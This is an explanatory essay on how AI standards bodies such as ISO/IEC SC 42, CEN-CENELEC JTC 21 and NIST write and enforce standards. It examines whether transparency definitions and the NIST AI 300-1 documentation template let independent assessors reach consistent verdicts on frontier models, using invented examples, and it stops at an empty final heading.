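# What technical standards bodies can and cannot specify about model transparency

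## How AI standards are written and what force they have

Technical standards are documents in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for a whole field to reuse. Standards exist for screw threads and paper sizes, and since the late 2010s standards bodies have also written them for artificial intelligence. Many of the AI standards define properties that people want an AI system to have. The main ones are transparency (roughly, that people with a stake in the system receive relevant information about it), explainability (that a person can understand the reasons for its behaviour) and trustworthiness (that it meets expectations in a way somebody can verify). Companies rely on these definitions in contracts and audits, and the European Union has tied part of its AI law, the AI Act, to standards. To serve these purposes, the definitions should lead two assessors,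 working separately with the same model and the same document, to the same verdict.

### The bodies and their documents

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote under the procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026). Outside organisations can comment and send experts but cannot vote. In the IEEE Standards Association, part of the engineers' professional body IEEE, individuals or companies vote instead of countries. In Europe, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are also national bodies, develops AI standards.

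The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency that writes its own frameworks after public comment. These frameworks are voluntary, and they are not consensus standards because no committee of members votes on them. NIST also contributes to the consensus process. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft that the agency plans to give to the committee representing the United States in SC 42. After that, NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

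These bodies publish several types of document, and the type decides whether anyone can conform to it.

| Document | Can it hold requirements? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | Yes | A subject on which members have reached consensus |
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Yes | A subject still developing, or one without enough support for a full standard |
| ISO/IEC Technical Report | No | Surveys, the state of the art, the reasoning behind a standard |
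| IEEE standard | Yes | Mandatory provisions for those who claim conformity |
| IEEE guide | No | Alternative approaches to good practice |
| European Standard (EN) | Yes | A standard that national members must adopt as their own |
| NIST framework | No | Voluntary guidance from a government agency |

A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so it gives a supplier nothing to conform to. Technical Specifications can contain requirements, but ISO/IEC allow two competing specifications on the same subject, so products advertised as conforming to "the specification" may meet different requirements. A document's title can mislead readers about its force. For example, the JTC 21 document on AI conformity assessment, which the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité lists as published, is a Technical Report. The site counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in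 development. Drafts of European Standards carry the prefix "prEN".

### Shall, should, may and can

Inside a document, force depends on the verb. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), a requirement conveys "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone who deviates from it loses the right to claim conformity. Drafters signal a requirement with "shall". An invented sentence about a language model shows what happens when the verb changes:

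- "The provider *shall* report the model's error rate in each supported language." This is a requirement. A provider who leaves out one language does not conform.
- "The provider *should* report the model's error rate in each supported language." This is a recommendation. A provider can ignore it and still conform.
- "The provider *may* report the model's error rate in each supported language." This is a permission, and silence is equally acceptable.
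- "The provider *can* report the model's error rate in each supported language." This is a statement of fact about what is possible. It asks for nothing.

ISO/IEC do not use "must" for a standard's own requirements. They reserve it for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or national legislation. IEEE drafters also avoid "must" for requirements, according to the copy of their style rules in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*.

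Even the word "shall" in a standard binds only those who choose to claim conformity. A standard becomes an obligation when a law or contract refers to it. Amironesei and Dunietz say that "shall" in their own draft sets the conditions for a valid claim and is not intended as regulation.

Along with using these verbs, a standard divides its text into normative elements, which state the scope and the provisions, and informative elements, such as background notes, which help the reader understand or use them. A definition fits awkwardly into this scheme because it fixes what a word means for the rest of the document but contains no "shall". Nobody can therefore conform to a definition of transparency, and the definition matters in practice only once a requirement uses the word.

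### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. The committee takes it on if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and enough of them, normally five, promise to provide experts. Those experts write a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft for comment, and national bodies argue about technical content mainly at this stage.

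All national bodies then vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO/IEC publish it. If it needs technical changes, the members normally vote on a final draft under the same thresholds, and nobody may alter its technical content at that stage. Projects generally have 36 months to reach the approval stage, and those that exceed their limit are cancelled.

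Before the enquiry vote, the committee's chair has to judge whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC define this as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, and by a process that tries to take all views into account. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if its holders voice it in minuted meetings and maintain it, they make up an important part of the interests concerned, and it is incompatible with what the committee has otherwise agreed. The leadership decides case by case whose interests are concerned. It must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but it need not succeed. Objectors have no veto, but they can appeal.

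Consensus is some evidence that committee members can accept a text, but rather weak evidence that assessors will apply it alike, because a vague word can be what allows the members to agree. To check consistency directly, a committee can pause a project for interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same method and compare results. The pause does not count against the project's time limit. ISO/IEC do not make such testing a general condition of publication. After publication, testing laboratories and certification bodies can request clarification of a doubtful passage, but a clarification cannot change any provision.

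JTC 21 works in a similar way, with a public enquiry followed by a formal vote of the national members. For AI, an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft with a positive enquiry result skip the formal vote, and the committee leaves the enquiry comments for the next version. This saves time but means publishing a text with known objections still unresolved. Participation has also become an issue. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, according to the Council of the EU, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the European Commission, in late November, for more openness about how these standards are developed.

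### Presumption of conformity and Annex Z

European standards can acquire a legal effect that ISO/IEC and IEEE documents lack on their own. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standard should support. If the Commission later cites the resulting standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product whose provider follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still obey the law, but does not have to justify its own method in detail.

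The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) sets out a three-step check that officials carry out before the Commission cites a standard. They confirm the formalities, identify which legal requirements the standard aims to cover, and assess whether it satisfies them, in light of the law, the request and the state of the art. A positive result indicates "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". The Commission can also cite a standard with a notice that limits what it covers. Under the checklist, terminology and definitions alone cannot confer any presumption of conformity, so a provider cannot gain that presumption from a vocabulary standard that defines "transparency".

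A table at the back of the standard, known as Annex Z (formally Annex ZA for CEN and ZZ for CENELEC), links clauses to the law. In an invented example, one row might pair clause 7.2, "the provider shall report error rates by language", with a particular paragraph of the AI Act. *Annex Z* (Mlanao, 2025), a training webinar for standards drafters, gives the rules for filling in the table. It must point to specific clauses instead of whole chapters. A standard may cover only some of the legal requirements, but the table must accurately reflect what it covers. Consultants working for the Commission assess the drafts but may not help write the standard or advise the committee on how to make it compliant.

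Annex Z is informative, so it creates no requirements itself. It shows which requirements count towards which piece of law. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption and invites litigation. But even a precise mapping can't make a vague clause clear. If clause 7.2 read "the system shall be transparent", the table would link an unclear legal duty to an unclear technical one.

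EN 18286:2026 was the first AI standard to complete this route. It covers quality management systems, the procedures by which a provider organises its work. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. Following the standard supports a claim about how a provider is organised, which is different from a claim that anyone can understand the provider's model.

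### A test for definitions

A definition is *operationalizable* if it tells independent assessors what to examine, how to examine it and what counts as passing, so that their verdicts agree and track the property meant. That breaks down into five questions:

1. **Object.** What does the assessor examine?
2. **Procedure.** What steps does the assessor follow?
3. **Criterion.** Which result is a pass?
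4. **Agreement.** Do assessors who work separately reach the same verdict?
5. **Validity.** Does a pass go together with the property people wanted?

A careful reader can determine an assessment's object, procedure and criterion from the standard's text and any test method it refers to. Establishing agreement and validity requires evidence from running the assessment more than once and comparing the verdicts with something outside it.

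ISO/IEC's drafting rules allow only requirements that someone can verify. They ban the phrases "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" as subjective, and they forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. Where possible, drafters should specify how a product must perform and leave its design open. In the rules' own example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, whereas a performance requirement would state the stability and strength tests that the table has to withstand.

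Consider an invented furniture standard that requires a table top to sag by no more than 5 millimetres after carrying 50 kilograms at its centre for one hour. The object is the assembled table, the procedure is to place the weight, wait and measure, and the criterion is the 5-millimetre limit. Two competent laboratories should agree except on tables very close to the limit, and if they do not, an interlaboratory trial will reveal the problem. The test's validity is less certain than it looks, because buyers want a table that survives years of use, and one that holds a still weight for an hour may work loose after a thousand knocks. Engineers can check this by following tables in use or loading them repeatedly, and can then improve the test.

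A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is much harder to standardise. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters, numerical values that training adjusts until the model performs well. Engineers do not write these values as rules that someone could inspect, and Bisconti and Galisai note that many AI systems have no mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Fixing the random seed and the software versions can remove this variation in a laboratory, but often fails to reproduce the conditions in which people use the model. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want reproducibility to mean that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, rather than that outputs are identical. A general-purpose model also has many uses, and an error rate that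 is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A horizontal standard, one meant for all sectors, cannot set a single meaningful threshold for both, so Bisconti and Galisai leave thresholds to profiles, which are add-on documents for particular sectors or uses. Providers also update their models often, so a verdict may describe a version that customers no longer use.

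The sentence "The model shall be transparent" is worded as a requirement, but it does not specify what must be transparent. That could be the parameters, the documentation, or the whole product, including the filters that screen the model's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model, which excludes such filters, though they acknowledge that people sometimes use the word more widely. The sentence also gives no procedure or criterion for assessing transparency. Without misreading it, one assessor could pass the model because the provider's long technical report is thorough, while another could fail it because nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer. The validity of the assessment cannot yet be examined, because there is no settled verdict to compare with anything else.

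Drafters can fix much of this with a narrower requirement, such as "The provider shall publish a list of the datasets used in training." With a definition of "dataset" and a rule on how complete the list must be, two assessors with access to the provider's records could probably agree. The problem then becomes validity, because a complete list shows something about where the model came from but very little about why it refused a particular request. For complex products, ISO/IEC's rules similarly let a standard specify how to measure performance and require the supplier to state the data, instead of setting exhaustive performance requirements. But the rules exclude this approach for requirements on health and safety, which are among the AI Act's central concerns.

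## Transparency as information that reaches stakeholders

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is SC 42's main AI vocabulary, and it was written so that other standards could reuse its terms. It defines transparency in terms of information about a system reaching its stakeholders. A developer can satisfy this kind of definition with documents alone, without anyone looking inside the model.

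### The ISO/IEC and NIST definitions

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". The later ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), repeats this wording in its clause on the concept of transparency, but its introduction has a different version, in which "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Both passages cite the same clause of ISO/IEC 22989.

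The two versions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model, and the model's developer describes it on a web page that no applicant visits. The developer has made the information available, but the applicants have not received it. The word "relevant" also describes the people who should be informed in the first version, but the information itself in the second.

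NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) describes transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. NIST therefore treats transparency as a matter of degree, while ISO/IEC's wording seems to make it a yes-or-no property. NIST's audience is also narrower than ISO/IEC's. If a stranger types your name into a chatbot, you have a stake in the answer, but arguably you never interact with the system. Because NIST sets no level at which a system counts as transparent, two assessors could agree that one model is more transparent than another and still disagree about whether either is transparent enough. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) gives NIST's transparency a wider meaning by presenting it as emphasising interpretability, which NIST lists as a separate characteristic.

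### Stakeholders, relevance, understanding and truth

ISO/IEC 22989 defines "stakeholder" very broadly. The definition, as quoted in Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available* (2023), covers any individual, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected" by it. Somebody who wrongly believes that a model harmed them is therefore a stakeholder. ISO/IEC also list the roles that parties can have in relation to an AI system: provider, producer, customer, partner, subject (roughly, someone the system affects) and relevant authorities. A popular chatbot's stakeholders include a large part of the public.

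Neither version of the definition specifies whether all stakeholders must get the information or only some. On the strictest reading, every stakeholder must get everything relevant to them. No frontier model could meet that standard, because its developer could not list all the stakeholders. On the most lenient reading, almost any product passes, because only one stakeholder has to get one relevant fact, and a product's buyers at least know what it is for. The drafters presumably meant something in between, but only the words "relevant" and "appropriate" could indicate where.

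ISO/IEC 12792 largely leaves it to the organisation making the disclosure to decide what those words mean in each case. The organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each piece of information and "define the appropriate level of transparency needed for its specific use case". This is practical because the developer knows best what information exists and what harm it could do. But the developer also has the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure, and the definition gives an assessor who disagrees no criterion for overruling the developer's judgement.

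ISO/IEC 12792 treats better understanding as a possible result of access to information, but does not require stakeholders to understand what they receive for a system to count as transparent. ISO/IEC 22989 describes information as data that somebody has put in context "so that it is interpretable", but does not specify who should be able to interpret it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a much stricter definition of transparency, under which people without a technical background must be able to access and understand a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes. No frontier model would meet this definition today, because even its developers understand only parts of those mechanisms.

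The wording also doesn't require the information to be true. ISO/IEC 12792 gives the examples of a customer who uses the information to decide whether a system suits its situation and an auditor who uses it to check conformity. Neither could do this with false information, so the drafters must have assumed that disclosures would be accurate. But an assessor could confirm that a report exists and has reached its readers without noticing that a test score in it is wrong.

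ISO/IEC define transparency as a property of the system, although it depends on what the provider tells people. If two companies ran identical copies of a model and only one company documented its copy, only that company's system would be transparent under this definition. An assessor therefore has to examine the disclosures and their audience as well as the software.

The definition also refers to systems, but much of the concern about frontier AI is about models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a 2025 ISO/IEC specification that defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". A system is the larger engineered product that generates the outputs. A chatbot company could tell its users a great deal about the product, such as its permitted uses and how it stores conversations, but almost nothing about the model inside it.

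### What ISO/IEC 12792 lists

ISO/IEC 12792, a 45-page document sold for 181 Swiss francs, makes the definition more specific. It is a four-level taxonomy of "information elements", which are items that somebody might disclose about an AI system. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Some information elements | What a language-model developer might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Context (clause 7) | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures | The water that its data centres use |
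| System (clause 8) | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, logging, runtime measurements | That nobody should use the chatbot to set drug doses |
| Model (clause 9) | Type of technology, procedure for building the model, hyperparameters, computational costs | The number of chips it trained the model on |
| Dataset (clause 10) | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | The share of the training text that is in English |

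The levels are modular, so one organisation's documentation can refer to another's. ISO/IEC use general-purpose models as their example. The developer of an openly released model can document the model itself under clause 9 and its recommended and precluded uses under clause 8. If a medical software company then builds a tool on the model for sorting patients by urgency, it writes its own clause 8 documentation for the tool and refers to the developer's clause 9 documentation. It can leave out any uses the developer listed that are irrelevant to sorting patients. This saves work, but only if the developer has documented the model.

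Clause 9 is the natural place to look for information about the inside of a frontier model. ISO/IEC describe its subject as the internal functioning of the system, at the level of model components and algorithmic processes. Most of its headings concern how engineers built the model and what it runs on, including the algorithm, the hardware and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). A developer could fill in all of these for a language model without knowing why it gives a particular answer.

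One clause 9 heading, "Features extracted from input data", comes closer to the model's inner workings. ISO/IEC define a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, and add that a feature representation should contain all the useful information about it. The definition fits a credit-scoring model whose engineers chose income and age as inputs, but a language model forms its own internal features during training, without anyone choosing them. Under this heading, one developer might write "text, split into short pieces" and another might attach a long list of research findings about what the model represents internally, and either answer could fit the definition.

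### Does the taxonomy require disclosure?

The scope of ISO/IEC 12792 is to "assist" stakeholders in identifying and addressing transparency needs. Its overview uses "can" rather than the "shall" of a requirement: organisations can consider all four levels, and documenting a general-purpose model in two of them can be useful.

Clause 5.3, on constraints, applies to the elements at all four levels. ISO/IEC describe these elements as useful to consider in at least some cases but not necessarily applicable to every system. For example, a computer vision system may have no language variety to report, and a new type of system has no competitor to compare it with. Other exceptions protect someone's interests. A contract may forbid a developer to name who funded a dataset, and publishing the pay of the workers who labelled the data may violate their privacy. An organisation can also consider whether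 a disclosure would do more harm than good.

The most important constraint for frontier models concerns clause 8.6, "Access to internal elements". ISO/IEC give source code as an example and say that releasing it is not appropriate if it includes proprietary code. The code for a closed frontier model is proprietary almost by definition, so a developer can withhold it from the public and remain consistent with the standard, though it can still give an auditor confidential access. ISO/IEC added clause 5.3 late in the drafting. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), the draft that national bodies voted on at the enquiry stage, had no separate clause on constraints.

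ISO/IEC 12792 therefore lists what a developer could disclose without requiring any particular item. Free previews end at clause 5.4, so a "shall" may appear later, but clause 5.3 would still let an organisation treat the element in question as inapplicable or inappropriate. Any requirement to disclose a particular item has to come from outside the standard. *AICat* (2025) proposes a machine-readable format for catalogues of AI systems that has the same limitation. The format can mark an element as mandatory, recommended or optional, but deciding which label applies under the AI Act takes additional guidelines and codes of conduct.

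CEN has approved ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged as a European Standard, so the national bodies must withdraw any conflicting standards. This approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the same limit applies to all SC 42 documents.

### Seven documents compared

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares the meaning of transparency in seven documents. Three of them are ISO/IEC 22989, the AI Act and IEEE 7000, a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns in system design. The other four are ethics guidelines by an expert group of the European Commission, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, a specification by the German engineering association VDE and a guideline by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

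They drew up 24 criteria. The first is whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. Three concern stages in a system's life (development, operation and retirement), eleven concern the subject of the information, such as training data, learned parameters, error modes or the provider's business interests, and nine concern the audience. At least two of the researchers read each document and rated it "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each criterion. If the readers disagreed, a group of at least five decided, and if the group could not fully agree, the rating was "unclear".

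The published ratings add up as follows:

| Document | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Fraunhofer IAIS guideline | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert group's ethics guidelines | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| OECD framework | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| IEEE 7000 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| VDE specification | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| **All seven** | **115** | **28** | **25** |

About two-thirds of the 168 ratings are "yes", which suggests a good deal of common ground. All seven documents connect transparency with training data, development, operation and users, and all accept that different audiences need different information. But ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 differ on 12 of the 24 criteria, even though their totals are identical. For example, ISO/IEC 22989 links transparency to explanations of particular outputs and to learned parameters, while IEEE 7000 links it to neither. IEEE 7000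 includes non-users affected by a system as an audience, but ISO/IEC 22989 does not name them as one, despite its broad definition of a stakeholder.

The documents differ most on who should be informed. Only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly name regulators as an audience. Only the AI Act clearly names companies that build new products on another company's general-purpose model, as many businesses do with frontier models. Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two of the documents conceive of transparency in fully compatible ways. They attribute this partly to drafters defining transparency through the measures they propose instead of settling the concept first.

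These ratings are a small test of whether careful readers can apply transparency criteria consistently, and the result is mixed. As the criteria are worded, any document that names users as an audience also defines target audiences. Yet ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 both get a "no" for defining target audiences, and between them they get six "yes" ratings for naming particular ones. The researchers may have had good reasons for these ratings, but the ratings do not follow from the criteria. They also publish only the final ratings, not how often the first two readers agreed.

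Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They chose the documents through discussions linked to Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI and derived the criteria from those same documents, so other texts could add new criteria. They did not cover ISO/IEC 12792. The documents date from 2019 to 2024, and some of the differences reflect their age, because most were drafted before powerful language models were on the market. One of them, IEEE 7000, is not specifically about AI. The study gives fair evidence that these seven texts diverge, but it cannot show how assessors would judge an actual model.

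### Three disclosures

Three invented developers show what happens when assessors apply the ISO/IEC definition to models.

**A long report on a closed model.** The first developer sells access to its model online, keeps the code and parameters secret, and publishes a 200-page report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. One assessor passes the model because anyone can download the report and it covers many of the elements in ISO/IEC 12792. A second assessor asks what an auditor would need to check the developer's claims, finds nothing about the training data and fails the model. Both have read the definition correctly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, instead describes systems with low transparency as those whose internal workings are hard to inspect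 from outside. By that description, the closed model would have low transparency however long its report was.

**Parameters without documentation.** The second developer lets anyone download the model's parameters, also called weights, but publishes no documentation. Skilled engineers can run the model, test it and study its internals, which they cannot do with the first developer's model, but ordinary users learn nothing from the release. Whether the engineers have received *information* is debatable. ISO/IEC 22989 allows information to be numeric but requires it to be data in a context that makes it interpretable, and billions of unexplained numbers hardly meet that condition.

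The ISO/IEC definition uses the word "transparency" for several different kinds of knowledge. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes how the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency into knowledge of the rules a system follows, of the code that carries them out, and of particular runs, including the inputs and hardware. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Engineers who download the weights can record every detail of their own runs and still not know what rules the model follows. A reader of the 200-page report may know something about the model's general design but can't inspect a single run.

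The third developer gives the regulator everything, including the training data, the internal test results and a copy of the model, and tells the public nothing. ISO/IEC 22989 includes authorities among its stakeholder roles. If the material would help attackers, clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 12792 supports keeping it from everyone else, so an assessor could reasonably say that appropriate information has gone to the relevant stakeholder. A second assessor could object that customers and affected people are also stakeholders and got nothing, not even a list of precluded uses. NIST's wording is clearer here. It measures transparency by what is available to people who interact with the system, so the developer scores very low, however much the regulator knows.

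All three developers can pass or fail under the ISO/IEC definition, depending on which stakeholders the assessor has in mind and what those people are supposed to do with the information. Of the five questions, the definition roughly covers what object to examine, but it provides no procedure and no criterion for passing, so assessors would need something outside the text to reach agreement.

### The case for a broad definition

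It would be unfair to judge ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 only as tests, because they have other purposes. The stated objectives of ISO/IEC 12792 include giving people with different backgrounds a consistent terminology and providing a basis for later standards on particular technologies, industries and regions. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, written for the British standards body BSI while the standard was still a draft, Serwano also called it a starting point for further work and said it was not meant as a detailed analysis.

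With a shared vocabulary, two suppliers that report "functional limitations" mean the same thing by it, so a hospital can compare their products. Without an agreed term, one supplier might list known errors and the other only the languages its product doesn't support.

There are also good reasons to keep the general definition loose. A single list of compulsory disclosures would be wrong for many systems, since a chatbot and a camera that counts cars raise different questions. A definition tied to today's model designs would soon be out of date. European drafters face the same pressure towards generality, because the Commission's standardisation request calls for standards that take into account the risks common to AI systems in general (*Lost in Vagueness*, 2025). If different audiences need different information, as all seven documents in Genovesi and colleagues' comparison accept, the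 details have to depend on the audience.

This is a good defence of the definition as a foundation, but it fails when someone uses the definition alone to support a claim. A company that calls its model "transparent in line with ISO/IEC 22989" invokes the authority of a standard but commits itself to almost nothing. Genovesi and colleagues' complaint that definitions and requirements often remain vague applies most strongly when nobody has yet written the more specific standards.

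A buyer can use a contract to turn items from the taxonomy into obligations without waiting for those standards. A hospital could write: "For each version of the model, the supplier shall disclose the intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses and data provenance described in ISO/IEC 12792." If the hospital also specified how much detail each item needs, two assessors checking the supplier's documents against the contract would probably agree on whether anything was missing. They would still have to test the model to find out whether the stated limitations were true.

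## Model documentation and logging

A documentation standard sets the headings of a record, what belongs under each one, and which ones are mandatory, so that each hospital writing disclosure clauses doesn't have to choose its own. Standards can specify the form of a record more exactly than almost anything else about a model, because two assessors reading the same document can both see whether a heading is there.

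Amironesei and Dunietz take this approach in their draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as AI 300-1, part of a project to write standards faster. NIST asked for comments by 16 September and said the next revision might be the final one.

The draft covers documentation that organisations publish about AI models and datasets. It applies to any type of model, from a small spam filter to a large language model, even if the model itself is secret. It uses "should" for its advice on how to organise the work, and its main requirements concern the finished document.

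### The template for models

The template groups the information a developer might give about a model under eight top-level headings, called "root fields". A developer must fill in a required field, should usually fill in a recommended one, and can ignore an optional one. The last column of the table gives the labels in the default profile, a stricter version in an annex to the draft.

| Root field | What it holds | Base template | Default profile |
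|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying Descriptors | Name, version, origin | Required | Required |
| 2. Intended Use | Applications the developer designed the model for | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage Rights and Restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| 4. Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
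| 5. Training | Training methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Test results, risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and Monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | The developer's policies and internal reviews | Recommended | Recommended |

Three rules apply to the fields:

- Every required field must be present and filled in.
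- A field that is present must contain information that matches its description, and nothing irrelevant to it.
- Information that matches a field's description must appear in that field, or the field must refer to it.

These rules make gaps easy to find. If a document has no Evaluation field, it should contain no test results, so a buyer does not have to search 200 pages for them. The rules also prevent a developer from padding the Evaluation field with unrelated material, such as company history.

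Assessors could still disagree about where a statement belongs when fields overlap. For example, "this model accepts images" might go under Identifying Descriptors, as part of a short description, or under Design, which covers the inputs a model expects. Amironesei and Dunietz ask reviewers whether the fields are distinct enough, and add that a little overlap may be acceptable.

### The shortest conformant document

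Suppose a developer sells online access to an imaginary frontier model called Larkspur 5. It wants to conform to the base template and disclose as little as possible. It could publish this:

> **Identifying Descriptors:** Larkspur 5, version 5.1.0

The one required field must give enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described. A name and version number are enough if the developer changes the number whenever it changes the model. If the developer sometimes adjusts the parameters without changing the number, the field describes several models and arguably doesn't meet the requirement.

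A stricter assessor might ask for a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the parameters that would almost certainly change if any parameter changed. But customers of a closed model could not check the hash themselves, because they don't have the parameters. So even the template's most exact requirement leaves some room for disagreement about evidence.

This document omits Larkspur 5's purpose, permitted users, size, training data, and test results, as well as the dangers its developer found and how to report an accident. It also omits the developer's governance, which the template recommends describing but doesn't require.

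A longer document could conform and still mislead people. Amironesei and Dunietz say that documentation "should" be factual and based on evidence, which makes this a recommendation rather than a requirement. Apart from the rule about identifying the model, no requirement in the template clearly makes a document non-conformant for containing a false statement. One assessor could argue that an invented test score isn't the "evidence" the Evaluation field is supposed to hold. Another could reply that the field contains the right kind of information and that accuracy is only recommended. Drafters could settle this by replacing "should" with a mandatory verb.

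### What profiles add

Anyone can write a profile of the template for a particular industry, technology, risk level or region. A profile can make an optional field recommended or required, but not the reverse. It can also add fields and set conditions for filling them in. A document that conforms to a profile must also conform to the base template.

A profile can also be stricter by requiring developers to omit information. For example, a profile for models with dangerous knowledge of biology might forbid developers to publish certain test questions. This would be consistent with the template, where test results are optional.

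The default profile is meant to suit many contexts. Under it, Larkspur 5 needs a short description, a version number for the documentation itself, and a licence, because customers use the model under specific terms. The developer has set no retirement date and does not ask users to credit it, so it can skip the fields that would otherwise cover those matters. The shortest document now looks like this:

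| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Larkspur 5 |
| Description | A large language model that accepts text and images and produces text |
| Version Identifier | 5.1.0 |
| Documentation Version Identifier | 1 |
| License | A link to the developer's terms of service |

Readers know roughly what kind of product it is and can look up the terms, but they learn nothing about training, tests or risks. The profile recommends a risk analysis if people have publicly documented harm from this model or similar ones, but a developer can omit it and still conform.

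The optional field "Explainability and Interpretability" covers any efforts to ensure that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs, and can work out how a different input would have changed them. A developer can complete it by describing what it tried, without showing that anything worked. The field for third-party evaluation is also optional, so readers may not find out whether anyone outside the company tested the model.

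A developer can claim conformity without meeting even the default profile. The claim must specify either the base template or a named profile, so a buyer who sees only "conforms to NIST AI 300-1" should ask which one. A profile's name is little evidence of how much the profile requires, because an industry group could call its profile "Advanced Frontier Assurance" and require only one more field than the base template.

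The default profile for datasets is stricter in places. For example, publishers must report personal information that they know a dataset contains, though a publisher who never looked may have nothing to report. These rules have limited force for the training data of a closed model, because the model profile only recommends documenting that data and lets developers relax the dataset requirements for information that they don't have or can't reveal.

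There is a reasonable case for requiring so little. Amironesei and Dunietz want the base template to work in every context, and a long list of required fields would burden a small company that publishes a spam filter. They expect profiles to be more demanding, because an organisation can choose another profile if one does not fit. The draft leaves it to others to impose stricter requirements. A regulator or large customer could write a frontier-model profile that requires test results, risk analyses and third-party evaluation, and a certification scheme could treat a profile's recommendations as requirements.

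### Arguments over how much to require

Industry groups had already asked for flexibility in their comments on NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), the plan for the draft. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and leave out algorithm types, parameter counts, and hyperparameters. Richards argued that these details could be sensitive and that documenting training data in detail could breach licences and invite lawsuits. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked for tiered documentation and more protection for proprietary information.

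The July 2026 draft still mentions all three items that the Chamber wanted removed, but it does not require developers to disclose them. It also recommends that public documents omit proprietary information. The security argument for secrecy seems strongest for details that would help someone get around a safeguard. It is weaker for the number of parameters, which is useful mainly to competitors estimating what a model costs to run. The draft has no test for what counts as proprietary, so developers decide that too.

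The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, was more concerned about whether people could use the documents. Its *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports on a listening session held before the July draft. It supports profiles as a way to combine common fields with sector-specific needs, calls for trials outside the technology industry, and warns that documentation without plain language becomes "performative".

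Amironesei and Dunietz recommend clear writing and, where it suits the organisation's objectives, testing documents with their intended readers, but they don't set a pass mark. A profile for hospitals could set one by requiring that at least nine out of ten purchasing managers who are given the document correctly identify which uses the developer advises against. Two assessors could run that test and compare results. Under the current recommendation, that a document be easy for its audience to understand, each assessor has to guess whether a document is clear enough.

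### What developers disclose

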